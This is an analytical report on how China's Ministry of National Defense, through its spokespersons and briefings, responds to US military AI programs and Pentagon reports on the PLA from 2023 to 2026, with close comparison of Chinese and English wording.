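# How China's Ministry of National Defense responds to US military AI programs and accusations

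## Who speaks for the Chinese military, and how to read what they say

China's Ministry of National Defense is the government body through which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces, deals with foreign militaries and the press. A few times a month, one of its spokespersons, always a uniformed officer, answers questions on military affairs. Some answers concern the US military's use of artificial intelligence, or US claims about the Chinese military. The ministry usually accuses the United States of pursuing hegemony by militarizing AI, that is, by letting it spread without restraint into weapons, targeting and command. In response, the ministry advocates "human primacy" (由人主导), the principle that people must lead military uses of AI and keep weapon systems under their control. The main party on the American side is the Pentagon, the US defense department, which the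 Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

In official Chinese usage, hegemony (霸权, baquan) means the domination of other states by force or pressure. Officials use the term as an accusation, usually against the United States. The government's 2019 defense white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, criticizes "growing hegemonism" and immediately afterward discusses American strategy and military spending.

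Intelligentization (智能化) is the PLA's term for building AI and related technology into its forces and its way of fighting. The PLA places it after mechanization and then "informatization", the spread of digital networks through the force. The term is approving, unlike "militarization", which implies blame.

### A ministry without command

China's Ministry of National Defense has less power than readers familiar with the Pentagon tend to assume. Its minister mainly represents the armed forces in public, with some responsibility for mobilization and defense education, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why the role of Chinese defence minister isn't exactly what it sounds*. The Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the armed forces. *Managing the PLA's Military Diplomacy* (Sbragia and Allen, 2022) notes that a state commission of the same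 name has the same members, except during a few months of changeover every five years.

The spokespersons work closer to the commission than their title suggests. Chen Xi, the newest of them, is deputy head of the Information Office of the commission's Office for International Military Cooperation, according to the official profile that Jiang Chenglong (2026) summarized in *Senior Colonel Chen Xi debuts as national defense spokesman*. The heading of the ministry's transcript, *2026年9月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), lists the same office as host of the 24 September 2026 press conference. Sbragia and Allen found Chinese reports from 2016 that described the office as one department with two nameplates, one for the commission and one for the ministry. They thought the two were the same organization but could not establish the exact link.

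When the ministry answers a question about American AI, the answer comes from an office of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. It therefore carries more weight as a statement of the military's public position than the ministry's limited formal powers would suggest, but this doesn't mean the spokesperson takes part in the commission's decisions.

It is harder to say who drafts the replies. *Analysis of the PRC's Ministry of National Defense Websites* (2025), by Exovera, a research firm that studies the PLA, judged that propaganda staff in the commission's Political Work Department probably run the Information Office and the website. That is an informed guess, and it fits poorly with Chen's profile, which puts the office under international cooperation. Both could be partly right if one department houses the spokespersons and another approves their statements. An earlier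 study of the office, *Media Relations in China's Military*, called it a vehicle for "centrally approved messages", which seems fair whichever department drafts the replies.

An announcement from January 2026 shows how the ministry's spokespeople can relay decisions made far above the ministry. Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, a spokesperson, told the press that two of the country's most powerful officers were under investigation: Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. *Senior military officials under investigation* (Jiang Chenglong, 2026) reported that the statement was brief and attributed the decision to the Party's Central Committee.

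### How a reply is made

The ministry began monthly press conferences in 2011. At first it admitted only reporters from the mainland, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and foreign journalists had to fax their questions. In July 2014 it let foreign journalists attend, as the South China Morning Post reported in *PLA lets foreign press attend monthly briefing for first time*. Blanchard noted in *China takes step at openness, allows foreigners at defence briefing* that the foreign ministry had generally been open to the foreign press already, and that the first defence briefing foreign journalists attended produced little concrete news.

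In early 2025 the ministry announced that it would hold three regular briefings a month instead of two and invite more outlets. In its notice, *国防部新闻发布将增频扩容*, it welcomed all kinds of questions, "even tricky ones". Under this schedule, it holds a full press conference near the end of the month and gives shorter releases in between. In 2026, for instance, Zhang Xiaogang held a press conference on 29 October, and Chen Xi gave releases on 6 and 13 November. The 6 November release appears in China Military's *2026年11月上旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026).

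A release uses the same question-and-answer format as a press conference but covers fewer topics. On 13 November, Chen discussed talks between the Chinese and US militaries, exchanges of young officers, Japan's security documents and a remark by the Philippine defense secretary, according to Xinhua's report of the release, *国防部新闻发言人就近期涉军问题答记者问* (Wang, 2026). The September press conference lasted 86 minutes and covered topics from space weapons to officer recruitment.

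The defense ministry identifies every questioner in its transcripts only as "journalist" (记者), whereas the foreign ministry names the outlet. A reader of a defense ministry transcript therefore cannot tell whether a hostile-sounding question came from a foreign news agency or from the PLA's own newspaper.

Many questions open with 据报道, "it is reported that". The phrase lets a journalist raise a claim without naming its source, and lets the spokesperson comment without confirming it. The ministry's *【双语】国防部:希望有关方客观理性看待中俄军事合作* (2026), a bilingual release of 17 July, is typical. The question cites a report of a Chinese-Russian naval exercise, then the views of "some analysts", and asks for comment. When asked about a Pentagon program, the ministry is therefore often reacting to press coverage, and anyone checking the reply has to identify that coverage and find out whether it was accurate.

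The same release shows why it matters whether a text is read in Chinese or English. In the Chinese version of the question, the analysts think China and Russia mean to break (打破) a world order dominated by the US and the West. In the English version, they are "committed to reshaping the West-dominated world order", which is milder and leaves out the United States. The ministry states in a note above the English transcript of the October press conference, *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of National Defense on October 29* (2026), that the English is "for reference" and that the Chinese text prevails if the two diverge.

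That transcript appeared on China Military, the PLA's English-language news site, on 13 November, fifteen days after the event. Short bilingual releases can come out the same day. Much of what the ministry publishes never appears in English. In the first half of December 2024, Exovera counted 58 new articles on the ministry's Chinese site and 18 on the English one, with only five on both. Older articles also drop off the sites, so failing to find a statement on them is weak evidence that the ministry never made one.

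### Are the questions arranged?

Some questions at the ministry's press conferences are probably vetted in advance, but the only evidence that has surfaced comes from other government events. In its *FCCC Statement on Press Conferences at the "Two Sessions"* (2021), the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China complained that officials at the annual meeting of parliament had asked some of the few foreign reporters invited to press conferences to submit questions or topics for approval. In its *FCCC Statement on Lack of Access to the Two Sessions* (2023), the club alleged that organizers had chosen every questioner ahead of time and screened the questions. A State Council Information Office notice (2026) for a press conference in March 2026 only invited journalists to email the questions that interested them. None of these cases involves the defense ministry, but it would be surprising if the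 military were less strict.

The ministry controls who attends. In its 2025 notice, it told outlets to apply with a stamped letter giving details of the organization and the journalist.

The transcripts offer mixed hints about whether questions are arranged in advance. In September, a journalist asked Jiang Bin about a baby delivered aboard a Chinese navy hospital ship in Mauritania. Jiang's answer included the number of patients treated (more than 7,500), the number of operations (more than 30), and the baby's name and its meaning. Advance notice would explain that detail, but so would a good briefing book. In October, someone asked Zhang Xiaogang why China's defense minister had skipped a regional defense ministers' meeting in the Philippines and sent an attaché instead. A press office would be unlikely to plant such an awkward question, although Zhang used it to attack a "self-serving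 politician" on the Philippine side.

Whether the ministry arranges some of the questions matters less for a study of what it says about AI, because the answers are official either way. An arranged question about the Pentagon's AI plans would suggest that the ministry wanted to speak on the subject. However, the questions are not a reliable measure of what journalists in Beijing care about.

### The people at the podium, and the other ministries

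The four spokespeople who matter here are all senior colonels. Wu Qian headed the Information Office in December 2024, when he took a question about exercises near Taiwan in the ministry's *【双语】国防部回应搞不搞演习* (2024). He stepped down as spokesperson in May 2025, according to the *Beijing News*. Jiang Bin first appeared as spokesman that month. *New spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense makes debut* (Jiang Chenglong, 2025) reports that he was born in 1982, graduated from the PLA's foreign languages university and began as an assistant translator. Chen Xi, born in 1983, studied at the PLA's former academy of international relations and first spoke for the ministry on 16 June 2026. Zhang Xiaogang was still taking questions in October 2026.

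The ministry's spokesmen take turns. Jiang handled the September press conference, Zhang the October one and Chen the November releases, so a different spokesman is not evidence of a change in policy. The backgrounds of Jiang and Chen suggest they were picked to deal with foreigners and the press. When a spokesman talks about algorithms or autonomous weapons, it is safest to assume that he is delivering a position others worked out.

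The defense ministry does not answer every question about the US military. On 3 March 2026 the foreign ministry published *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026). Shenzhen TV had asked about reports that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks, to find flaws that the US could exploit in a conflict. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that the US had been conducting cyberattacks on Chinese infrastructure, and positioning itself for more, since before AI was developed. She objected to Washington asking technology companies to serve its military and political aims, and said China had raised its concern through several channels.

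The foreign ministry took the question even though the program was the Pentagon's and the target was China. This was probably because the story was about cyberattacks, which the foreign ministry often discusses, and because that ministry briefs the press on most working days, while the defense ministry does so about three times a month. Mao's answer also differed from the defense ministry's usual line because it did not mention human control of weapons. The defense ministry raised that theme the same month in a statement on US military AI that invoked *The Terminator*.

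No clear rule determines whether the defense ministry or the foreign ministry answers a question about the military. The defense ministry regularly responds to the Pentagon's annual China Military Power Report, but when Reuters asked about a draft Pentagon report on China's missile silos in December 2025, the foreign ministry's Lin Jian answered. He said he was not familiar with the draft but criticized the United States over it (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on December 23, 2025*, 2025). The defense ministry sometimes defers to the foreign ministry. When asked in June 2026 about Chinese sanctions on the Philippine defense secretary, its spokesperson Chen Xi began by noting that the foreign ministry had explained the matter several times, according to Wang's *国防部新闻发言人陈曦就近期涉军问题答记者问* (2026). Formal negotiating positions are left to diplomats such as disarmament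 ambassador Shen Jian, who presented China's proposals on military AI at UN talks that month, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

The commerce ministry handles trade measures, including China's own export controls, so one would expect it to respond when the United States tightens limits on selling advanced chips to China. The defense ministry sometimes comments on those limits too, because the United States justifies them by citing the PLA.

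### What a reply can prove

A dated Chinese-language transcript that names the spokesperson is very good evidence of what position the Chinese military took in public, how it worded that position, and when. Much of the wording is standard, so if a phrase such as "human primacy" appears, changes or disappears over a series of replies, someone has probably approved the change. Timing is also useful, but there are only three regular briefings a month, so a ten-day gap between an American announcement and a Chinese reply may mean only that no briefing fell in between.

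These statements are poor evidence of what the PLA does. In June 2026, a journalist asked Chen Xi about a finding by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that China had continued to enlarge its nuclear arsenal over the past year. Chen replied that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires, and told the parties concerned to stop speculating. His claim may be sincere, but readers cannot check it from the reply because he gave no figure to compare with the institute's.

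The briefings reveal even less about what Chinese officers think among themselves. SWP's *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a study from a German foreign policy institute, describes the PLA's structures and decision-making as opaque, and the briefings do little to clarify them. At the October press conference, Zhang Xiaogang promised that the armed forces would resolutely follow the Party, the commission and Xi. His promise gave no hint of how few members the commission had recently had. According to NPR's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026), corruption investigations had left the seven-seat commission with two active members by early July, Xi and Zhang Shengmin.

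Replies about American weapons also leave out whether China has similar ones. In September 2026 a journalist asked Jiang Bin about the US Air Force secretary's confirmation that the United States has "space control weapons" in orbit. Jiang answered that China has always upheld the peaceful use of space and that the United States was turning it into a battlefield, but he did not say whether China has such weapons.

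## What the ministry has said about US military AI programs

Wu Qian set out most of the ministry's current position on military AI on 30 November 2023, two weeks after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California. He was answering a question that concerned the United States only indirectly. A journalist had cited media reports that China and the US might agree to limit military AI that operates without supervision, and asked for China's position.

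Wu neither confirmed nor denied the reports. According to the ministry's bilingual text, *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023), he began with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had recently announced, and China's position papers to the UN. He then called on all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible" attitude to developing and using AI in the military field. He said China opposed using an advantage in AI to harm other states' sovereignty and territorial security. He proposed exchanges with other countries to agree on norms that would prevent misuse of the weapons concerned and keep them under human control at all times.

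Wu did not accuse anyone. His call for prudence applied to China as much as to the United States, since both are major countries. The objection to exploiting an advantage in AI was probably aimed at the United States, because it was generally thought to be ahead.

Two English versions of this reply differ on human control of weapons. In the version on the PLA's news site, Wu wants to "ensure human control", while in the one on the Guangming news site he wants to "ensure absolute human control". The Chinese word is 永远 ("always"), which describes how long the control lasts, not how complete it is, so the Guangming version makes Wu's promise stronger than it was. Both English versions also omit "territorial security". Because Beijing counts Taiwan as its territory, that phrase would cover an American drone force built for a war over the island.

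### Replicator

The Pentagon had announced plans for such a force in August 2023, three months before Wu spoke, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, introduced the Replicator initiative. It aimed to deploy thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose, across several domains within 24 months, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) reported Hicks's argument that the United States could not win a future war with China using only weapons operated by people, and would also need vast numbers of AI-controlled systems.

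In September 2024, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin announced a second Replicator program, for defenses against small drones. His memo described the original program as on track. *US Navy confirms drone 'hellscape' for use against PLA in Taiwan Strait* (Choi, 2025) reports that a Navy official repeated that assurance in early 2025 and expected the first drones to meet their August 2025 deadline. The "hellscape" is a plan to use swarms of uncrewed systems against Chinese forces in the strait. Both assurances came before the deadline and from the department running the program, so they don't establish how many systems arrived. *Move Fast and Scale*, a later insiders' history of the initiative by Hicks and Sherman, still calls the outcomes "preliminary" in its summary.

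No ministry response to Replicator has been found under either its English name or its Chinese name, 复制者. This is surprising because Replicator was a large program of autonomous systems, and its sponsor had named China as the reason for it.

The ministry sometimes comments on named American programs. In May 2025 a journalist asked Zhang Xiaogang about Golden Dome, the missile defense system that Washington planned to finish within three years. Zhang replied that the system would open "Pandora's box". He said the United States was doing the most to turn space into a battlefield and urged it to stop.

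Perhaps no journalist asked about Replicator at a briefing, the ministry decided not to comment, or it did reply and the reply is no longer on its site. Wu's general language in November 2023 would cover Replicator, but he did not mention it, and his statement can hardly be counted as a response.

The Chinese scholars Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao argued in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* (2024) that the United States was reshaping its strategy around AI to win a competition among great powers. They expected this to push other states into similar changes. They also thought AI would weaken nuclear deterrence, because the technology spreads easily and its use is hard to trace. They advised China to watch American developments closely and prepare to respond, whereas the ministry has appealed for restraint. Both men work at a university in Shanghai, so their article is not evidence of the military's view.

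### March 2026: the *Terminator* statement

The ministry's most detailed criticism of American military AI came on 11 March 2026, when Jiang Bin took a question at one of the short releases. The journalist cited reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that US forces had used AI tools extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The journalist said these reports had caused deep concern about the ethics of war and what limits military technology should have.

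The demand for unrestricted use almost certainly referred to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, according to Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* (2026). Hours later Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. He gave the Pentagon itself six months to switch.

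The Pentagon needed that time because Claude was then its most widely deployed frontier model and the only one running on its classified systems. The Pentagon had also cleared Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, for classified use. The dispute began days before the United States struck Iran, which helps explain why the journalist asked about both in one question.

The claim about Venezuela and Iran is harder to trace. The journalist named no source, and Jiang did not say which tools US forces had used or for what purpose.

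Jiang's answer, which the ministry published in both languages as *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (2026), contains four charges.

**Unrestricted military use.** Jiang objected to pushing ahead with the militarization of AI without limits, the charge that most directly addresses the Pentagon's demand. This objection leaves room for military AI within limits, as does China's written position at the UN. In *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, a submission on the opportunities and risks of military AI, China accepts that states will develop "legitimate defense capabilities" and asks them to do so carefully.

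Jiang condemned the use of AI as a tool for violating the sovereignty of other countries, which in context means Venezuela and Iran. This charge depends little on AI. If an American strike violated Iran's sovereignty, it would have done so whether officers or software had picked the targets. Wu had raised sovereignty as a general principle in 2023, and Jiang could now apply it to two recent military operations.

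Jiang warned against letting AI "excessively affect war decisions", but did not say how much influence would be excessive. The phrase could describe commanders who follow a program's recommendations too readily. He also warned against giving algorithms power over life and death, which fits a weapon that selects and attacks people without a human decision. He said the practices he listed erode ethical restraint and accountability in war and could let the technology run so far out of control that the disaster in *The Terminator* comes true.

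Jiang then turned from conduct to motive, saying that China opposes using an advantage in AI and other new technologies to seek absolute military dominance. A military might demand unrestricted access to commercial software because it seeks dominance, or simply because it dislikes having a supplier set its rules. Jiang offered no evidence about which motive applied.

Jiang listed bad practices but did not say that the United States was responsible for them. That link came from the journalist's question. The only American reference in his answer was the film. Dawn wrote that China had "warned the United States", which was a fair conclusion from the exchange, but the wording was the newspaper's.

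Jiang also left out mass surveillance, one of the two uses of Claude that Anthropic had refused in the dispute that prompted the question. His charges did cover autonomous killing, but he did not mention Anthropic, although its refusal to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons was close to the ministry's own stated principle. His reasons are unknown, but praise for an American AI company would have been odd coming from a Chinese officer, and surveillance is an awkward subject for a Chinese official to raise.

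His proposals were much vaguer than his criticisms. He said that people must lead military uses of AI, and that countries should work through the UN and strengthen "risk prevention and control". He did not define what it means for people to lead or suggest a way to check whether a military was following this principle. He also did not offer talks with Washington. China was somewhat more specific in its UN submission. It said humans should be ultimately responsible, asked states to assess risks in advance and train their personnel, and called for efforts to reduce collateral casualties.

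### Hegemony in Chinese, dominance in English

The ministry released the March statement in Chinese and English together, and the two texts differ in three places that affect its meaning.

| Chinese text | Close translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 不加限制地推进人工智能军事化 | pushing ahead with the militarization of AI without limits | "unrestricted application of AI by the military" |
| 谋求绝对军事霸权 | seeking absolute military hegemony | "pursue absolute military dominance" |
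| 人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导 | people must lead military applications of AI | the same, plus a clause putting "all relevant weapon systems" under human control |

"Dominance" describes military strength without the blame that "hegemony" carries. The English text also omits "militarization", so it reads more like a warning about technology, while the Chinese text continues Beijing's long-running complaint about American power. The ministry's translators did not need to avoid "hegemony", since the English edition of the 2019 defense white paper uses "hegemonism".

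The ministry also chose a harsher term than Chinese diplomats did. In the UN submission, the government opposes seeking "absolute military advantage" (绝对军事优势), which a state could hold without dominating anyone. The term in Jiang's answer, 霸权 ("hegemony"), adds an accusation of domination.

The English text of Jiang's 11 March answer makes the ministry's commitment look firmer than the Chinese does, because it adds an explicit statement that weapon systems must be under human control. The Chinese includes the principle that people must lead, but not this statement. Under the ministry's usual rule, the Chinese version prevails, so the added clause doesn't count. The difference probably matters little, because Wu had made the same commitment in Chinese in 2023 and Jiang made it again in September 2026. Most likely, a translator filled in a standard line.

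News reports changed the emphasis again. *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), the English report from the state news agency Xinhua, opened with human control and omitted *The Terminator*. Dawn opened with the film, so its report read as a warning of catastrophe rather than a statement of principle.

### July 2026: an accusation about rules

At the press conference on 30 July 2026, just after China had hosted the World AI Conference, a journalist told the ministry that some analysts believed China was courting developing countries to build a system of military AI rules under its own leadership. The journalist said these analysts also believed China wanted to use the rules to hold back American research.

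Jiang did not answer the point about rules. He said China firmly opposed stretching the concept of national security, politicizing and weaponizing AI, and starting a new arms race in the field, as Wang reported for Xinhua. "Weaponizing" (武器化) could mean building AI into weapons, but next to "politicizing" it could equally mean using access to AI as a weapon against other countries. Jiang then described China as a provider of international public goods in AI.

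The suspicion in the question deserved a better answer. A country that trails in a technology gains more from limits on it than the leader does, and China asks for restraint above all from major powers with an advantage. That gives China an interest in such rules, though it doesn't make the rules bad. Jiang could have said that China would accept the same limits on its own forces, but he did not do so in Wang's account.

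One change of wording in July came from Xi. In 2023 and March 2026, the spokesmen had paired "people-centered" with 智能向善 ("AI for good"). In July, after referring to Xi's speech at the conference, Jiang used 向上向善 (roughly "toward progress and good") and said AI should become a source of "common prosperity" and "common security". He used the same phrases in September.

### September 2026: a reply during a state visit

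On 24 September 2026 Xi was in the United States on a state visit. In Beijing that afternoon, a journalist told Jiang that, according to American media, the US military had widely used AI in its operations, and asked for comment. The question closely resembled the one from March.

A news flash from Sina Finance, *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导* (2026), gives Jiang's reply in a single sentence. He said that people must lead military applications of AI, and that weapon systems must always be under human control and operate within international rules. The reference to international rules was new compared with March. The reply as reported contains only principles, with no mention of hegemony, sovereignty or killer algorithms and no criticism of Washington.

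The flash is not enough evidence to conclude that the ministry softened its line for the visit. Sina posted it at 16:14, while the press conference was still going on, and an editor hurrying to condense a long answer may well have kept the principles and cut the rest. Xinhua's English report in March kept most of Jiang's criticism but opened with human control, so a reader who saw only the opening would have thought the March statement mild too. Wang's Xinhua roundup of the September briefing left out the exchange on AI.

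The rest of the briefing is better evidence of how the visit affected the ministry's tone. Jiang criticized the United States by name over its space weapons that same afternoon, so the ministry was still willing to criticize American military technology during the visit. But he was gentler than Zhang had been about Golden Dome sixteen months earlier. Zhang accused Washington of violating principles of the Outer Space Treaty and urged it to stop its military build-up in space. In the ministry's September transcript, Jiang warned that American actions would speed up an arms race and damage humanity's common home, but he cited no treaty and made no demand. Two replies by different men about different programs don't prove much, but they are consistent with the ministry keeping its objections during the visit and expressing them more politely.

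Jiang was even warmer when a journalist asked about relations between the two militaries. He said meetings between the leaders gave those relations "irreplaceable" strategic guidance, and that China wanted more dialogue and practical cooperation. A week earlier, Defense Minister Dong Jun had called for international cooperation on AI at a security forum in Beijing, as Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* reported.

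The foreign ministry was more accommodating on AI two days after the briefing. A journalist pointed out that American officials had said "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" when describing the results of the visit. A ministry spokesperson replied that the leaders had discussed AI in depth and that China respected the American choice of words.

The wording of the questions, as well as timing, could explain the differences between the ministry's replies. Wu's mild 2023 statement followed a summit, but the journalist had also asked him for a position rather than a reaction to American actions. Jiang's harsh statement followed a strike on Iran, and the questioner practically invited him to condemn it. The September exchange is the best test because the question was so similar to March's, and a full text of the answer could largely settle the matter.

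### November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should be involved in decisions about military AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent presented this as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

The agreement, as Bessent described it, requires less than the ministry's own principle does. A person who approves a list of targets drawn up by software is involved in the decision but can hardly be said to lead it. Still, the agreement gave the ministry a reported American commitment that it could hold Washington to, which it had lacked in March.

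The ministry's tone toward the United States stayed cordial in November. In the release of 13 November, before the summit, Chen Xi said that stable military relations served both countries, and no journalist raised AI. On 26 November a journalist asked Chen whether, after the Shenzhen meeting, China would welcome a visit by the US defense secretary. Chen did not say yes or no, but promised to work with Washington to carry out the leaders' "important consensus". Another journalist cited an Australian think tank's finding that the war with Iran had weakened the US military and narrowed its lead over China to a record low. Chen replied, without mentioning the war, that China's defense policy is defensive and that it does not engage in arms races with anyone. In March, Jiang had answered a question about Iran with a warning about algorithms and killing.

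## How the ministry answers US reports and chip export controls

The ministry also responds to American claims about the PLA, which appear most regularly in the Pentagon's annual China Military Power Report. Recent editions have described Chinese plans for military AI in some detail. The ministry condemned the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions within a week of their release, but the published accounts of its replies contain nothing about AI.

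### Three editions and three replies

The Pentagon released the 2023 edition of its report on China's military on 19 October 2023, according to its website notice, *2023 China Military Power Report* (2023). Fox News described the AI claims in an edition from about that time, most likely the same one. The claims centered on "multi-domain precision warfare", a PLA concept for linking sensors, communications and command systems across all its forces. AI and big data would sort incoming information and help commanders find weak points in how US forces operate.

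Wu Qian replied on 25 October by accusing the Pentagon of speculating about China's nuclear capabilities, space and cyberspace, as the journalist Jiang Chenglong reported in *Beijing firmly opposes US report on Chinese military* (2023). He did not include AI in that list. Much of his answer concerned American conduct. He said the United States had been at peace for only 16 years of its history and had more than 800 overseas bases. He also said China had never started a war or occupied "a single inch" of another country's territory. The claim that China never started a war is hard to reconcile with its 1979 invasion of Vietnam, unless one accepts Beijing's description of the invasion as a counterattack in self-defense.

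The 2024 edition, published on 18 December 2024, went further on AI. According to Asia Times, the Pentagon wrote that the PLA expected to field "algorithmic warfare" and "network-centric warfare" capabilities by 2030, with different degrees of integration between people and machines. Algorithmic warfare means using AI in real operations to speed up decisions and keep soldiers out of danger. Network-centric warfare, an American idea from the 1990s, means connecting forces through information technology.

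DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* also quotes a narrower claim from that edition. According to the Pentagon, Chinese military researchers had complained that the PLA lacked people with the language skills and cultural knowledge to produce convincing foreign content, and generative AI could make up for the shortage. This claim rests on Chinese writings, so the ministry could have said that the Pentagon had misread them.

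Zhang Xiaogang replied in a written statement on 21 December. Global Times' *China's defense ministry slams Pentagon report on China's military development as deceptive* (2024) relays it almost in full, with no mention of AI. The shorter versions in Cao's *China opposes US report on China's military, security development* (2024) and Xinhua's *Defense ministry slams US report on Chinese military development* (2024) do not mention AI either.

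The Pentagon released *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (US Department of Defense, 2025), the twenty-fifth report in the series, on 23 December 2025 (Erickson, 2025, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*). The Pentagon wrote that Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the gap with the leading American large language models during 2024. It listed three military uses for such models: writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions, and tailoring fake content for influence campaigns. It also wrote that China was investing in AI for uncrewed systems and for collecting and analyzing intelligence.

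These claims were more cautious than the headlines about them. The Pentagon described a PLA that was still working out its theory and doctrine for "intelligentized" warfare and experimenting with AI. It judged that the PLA was "almost certainly" trying to use more AI in its wargames, but this gives little information about the results. The chapter on new technologies did not repeat the forecast for 2030, though the Pentagon may not have dropped it. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) explains that the new format concentrates on recent information and no longer restates older assessments.

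Asked about the 2025 edition at a press conference two days after its release, Zhang accused the United States of interfering in China's internal affairs and distorting its defense policy, according to Xinhua's *Defense ministry denounces US report hyping 'China military threat'* (2025). El Ciudadano's *China Strongly Rejects U.S. Defense Report, Accusing It of Exaggerating 'Military Threat'* gives more of his wording, and Zhitong Finance (2025) carried his opening remarks, in which he complained of "geopolitical prejudice". He doesn't mention AI in any of the three accounts. All of them are abridged, so he may have mentioned it in passing, but it was clearly not a main theme.

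The Pentagon warned about Chinese language models in the same month that it gave its own staff access to Google's Gemini through a new platform, GenAI.mil, and announced that xAI's Grok would follow. Zhang could easily have cited this to accuse Washington of militarizing AI, but he did not do so in the published accounts.

No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026, but the last two came out shortly before Christmas, so this one is not yet late.

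### What the replies have in common

The ministry's spokesmen rely on a few arguments in these replies. They deny that China is a threat, accuse the Pentagon of inventing one, and describe Chinese defense policy as defensive. They then spent the longest part of their 2023 and 2024 replies criticizing the United States for its wars, nuclear weapons, arms sales to Taiwan and alleged pursuit of hegemony.

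The ministry usually points to US military spending when the question is about money. On 26 December 2024, a journalist asked Zhang about the annual US defense bill, which authorized $895 billion. He replied that American military spending was already the world's largest and kept growing, which he took as proof of a "relentless pursuit of hegemony and expansion", according to Xinhua's *Beijing: China-US military exchanges not political show* (2024). The spending comparison is fair. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2024) put China's official defense budget at about $220 billion for 2023. But China could spend far less than the United States and still be building the weapons that the Pentagon describes.

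The claim about defensive policy is harder to assess because the two sides disagree about what the Chinese term "active defense" means. Zhang said in December 2025 that China follows a strategy of active defense. The Pentagon uses the same term but argues that the strategy combines a defensive posture at the strategic level with offensive and even preemptive action at lower levels. If so, a force could be "defensive" in the ministry's sense and still strike first in a battle. Zhang restated the policy without saying whether the Pentagon had described it correctly.

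The December 2025 reply was milder than the two before it. Zhang told the United States and its allies to stop "dangerous provocations", but the published accounts don't include a list of American wars or a charge of hegemony. The foreign ministry was harsher that day, though its spokesperson, Lin Jian, was answering a narrower question about passages on China and India. He said the Pentagon was trying to justify its "military hegemony" by driving a wedge between China and other countries, as Xinhua reported in *China opposes US report driving a wedge between China and other countries* (2025).

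Zhang may have been responding to a change in the Pentagon's tone. The preface to the 2025 edition described relations with China as stronger than they had been in many years and included an assurance that the United States did not want to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China". The preface contained less to be angry about, although the chapters that followed described preparations for a war over Taiwan in much the same terms as before.

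### One reply, sentence by sentence

Zhang's December 2024 statement is the best one to examine closely because so much of it is available in English. Global Times reported it in 29 sentences. The table lists them in order and marks those in which Zhang answered a specific Pentagon claim.

| Sentences | What Zhang said | Answer to a specific claim? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Pentagon distorted Chinese policy, spread rumors and exaggerated the threat | No. He did not identify a rumor |
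| 2–3 | China develops peacefully, has a defensive policy and contributes to global security | No |
| 4–7 | The US seeks hegemony, topples governments and wages illegal wars, and is the biggest threat to global security | No |
| 8 | China's nuclear policy is the most stable and predictable of any nuclear power | No |
| 9–10 | China will not use nuclear weapons first, keeps its arsenal at the minimum it needs and threatens nobody | Partly. The Pentagon had estimated the arsenal's size and growth |
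| 11–14 | The US has the most advanced arsenal, tests new warheads and spreads nuclear technology through its submarine pact with Britain and Australia | No |
| 15–18 | Taiwan is a domestic matter and a red line | No |
| 19–20 | Exercises near Taiwan are a just response to separatists and outside interference | Partly. He defended the exercises without citing a passage |
| 21–24 | The US is arming Taiwan and should stop | No |
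| 25 | Military ties are a crucial part of the wider relationship | No |
| 26 | China keeps communication with the US military open and effective | Partly. The Pentagon had accused China of using contacts as a reward or punishment |
| 27 | The US should take a constructive view of China's rise | No |
| 28–29 | The US has published deceptive reports for over 20 years and should stop | No |

At most five of the 29 sentences respond to anything in the Pentagon's report, and Zhang disputed none of its figures. The Pentagon had estimated that China had more than 600 operational nuclear warheads in mid-2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. Zhang replied that the arsenal was no larger than national security required, which is compatible with either estimate.

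English-language outlets again differed in how they reported the charge of hegemony. Global Times quoted Zhang as accusing the United States of maintaining "unilateral hegemony", while Cao's report in China Daily used "unipolar hegemony". Xinhua's report left out the word "hegemony".

Besides AI, Zhang ignored two other subjects in the Pentagon report. The Pentagon had suggested that China might be developing conventionally armed long-range missiles that could reach the continental United States. It had also added a section on corruption investigations among Chinese defense officials, as Wong reported in *Beijing takes aim at 'deceptive' Pentagon report on Chinese military*. Zhang's silence on algorithmic warfare therefore shouldn't be read as an admission or a sign that the subject is unusually sensitive.

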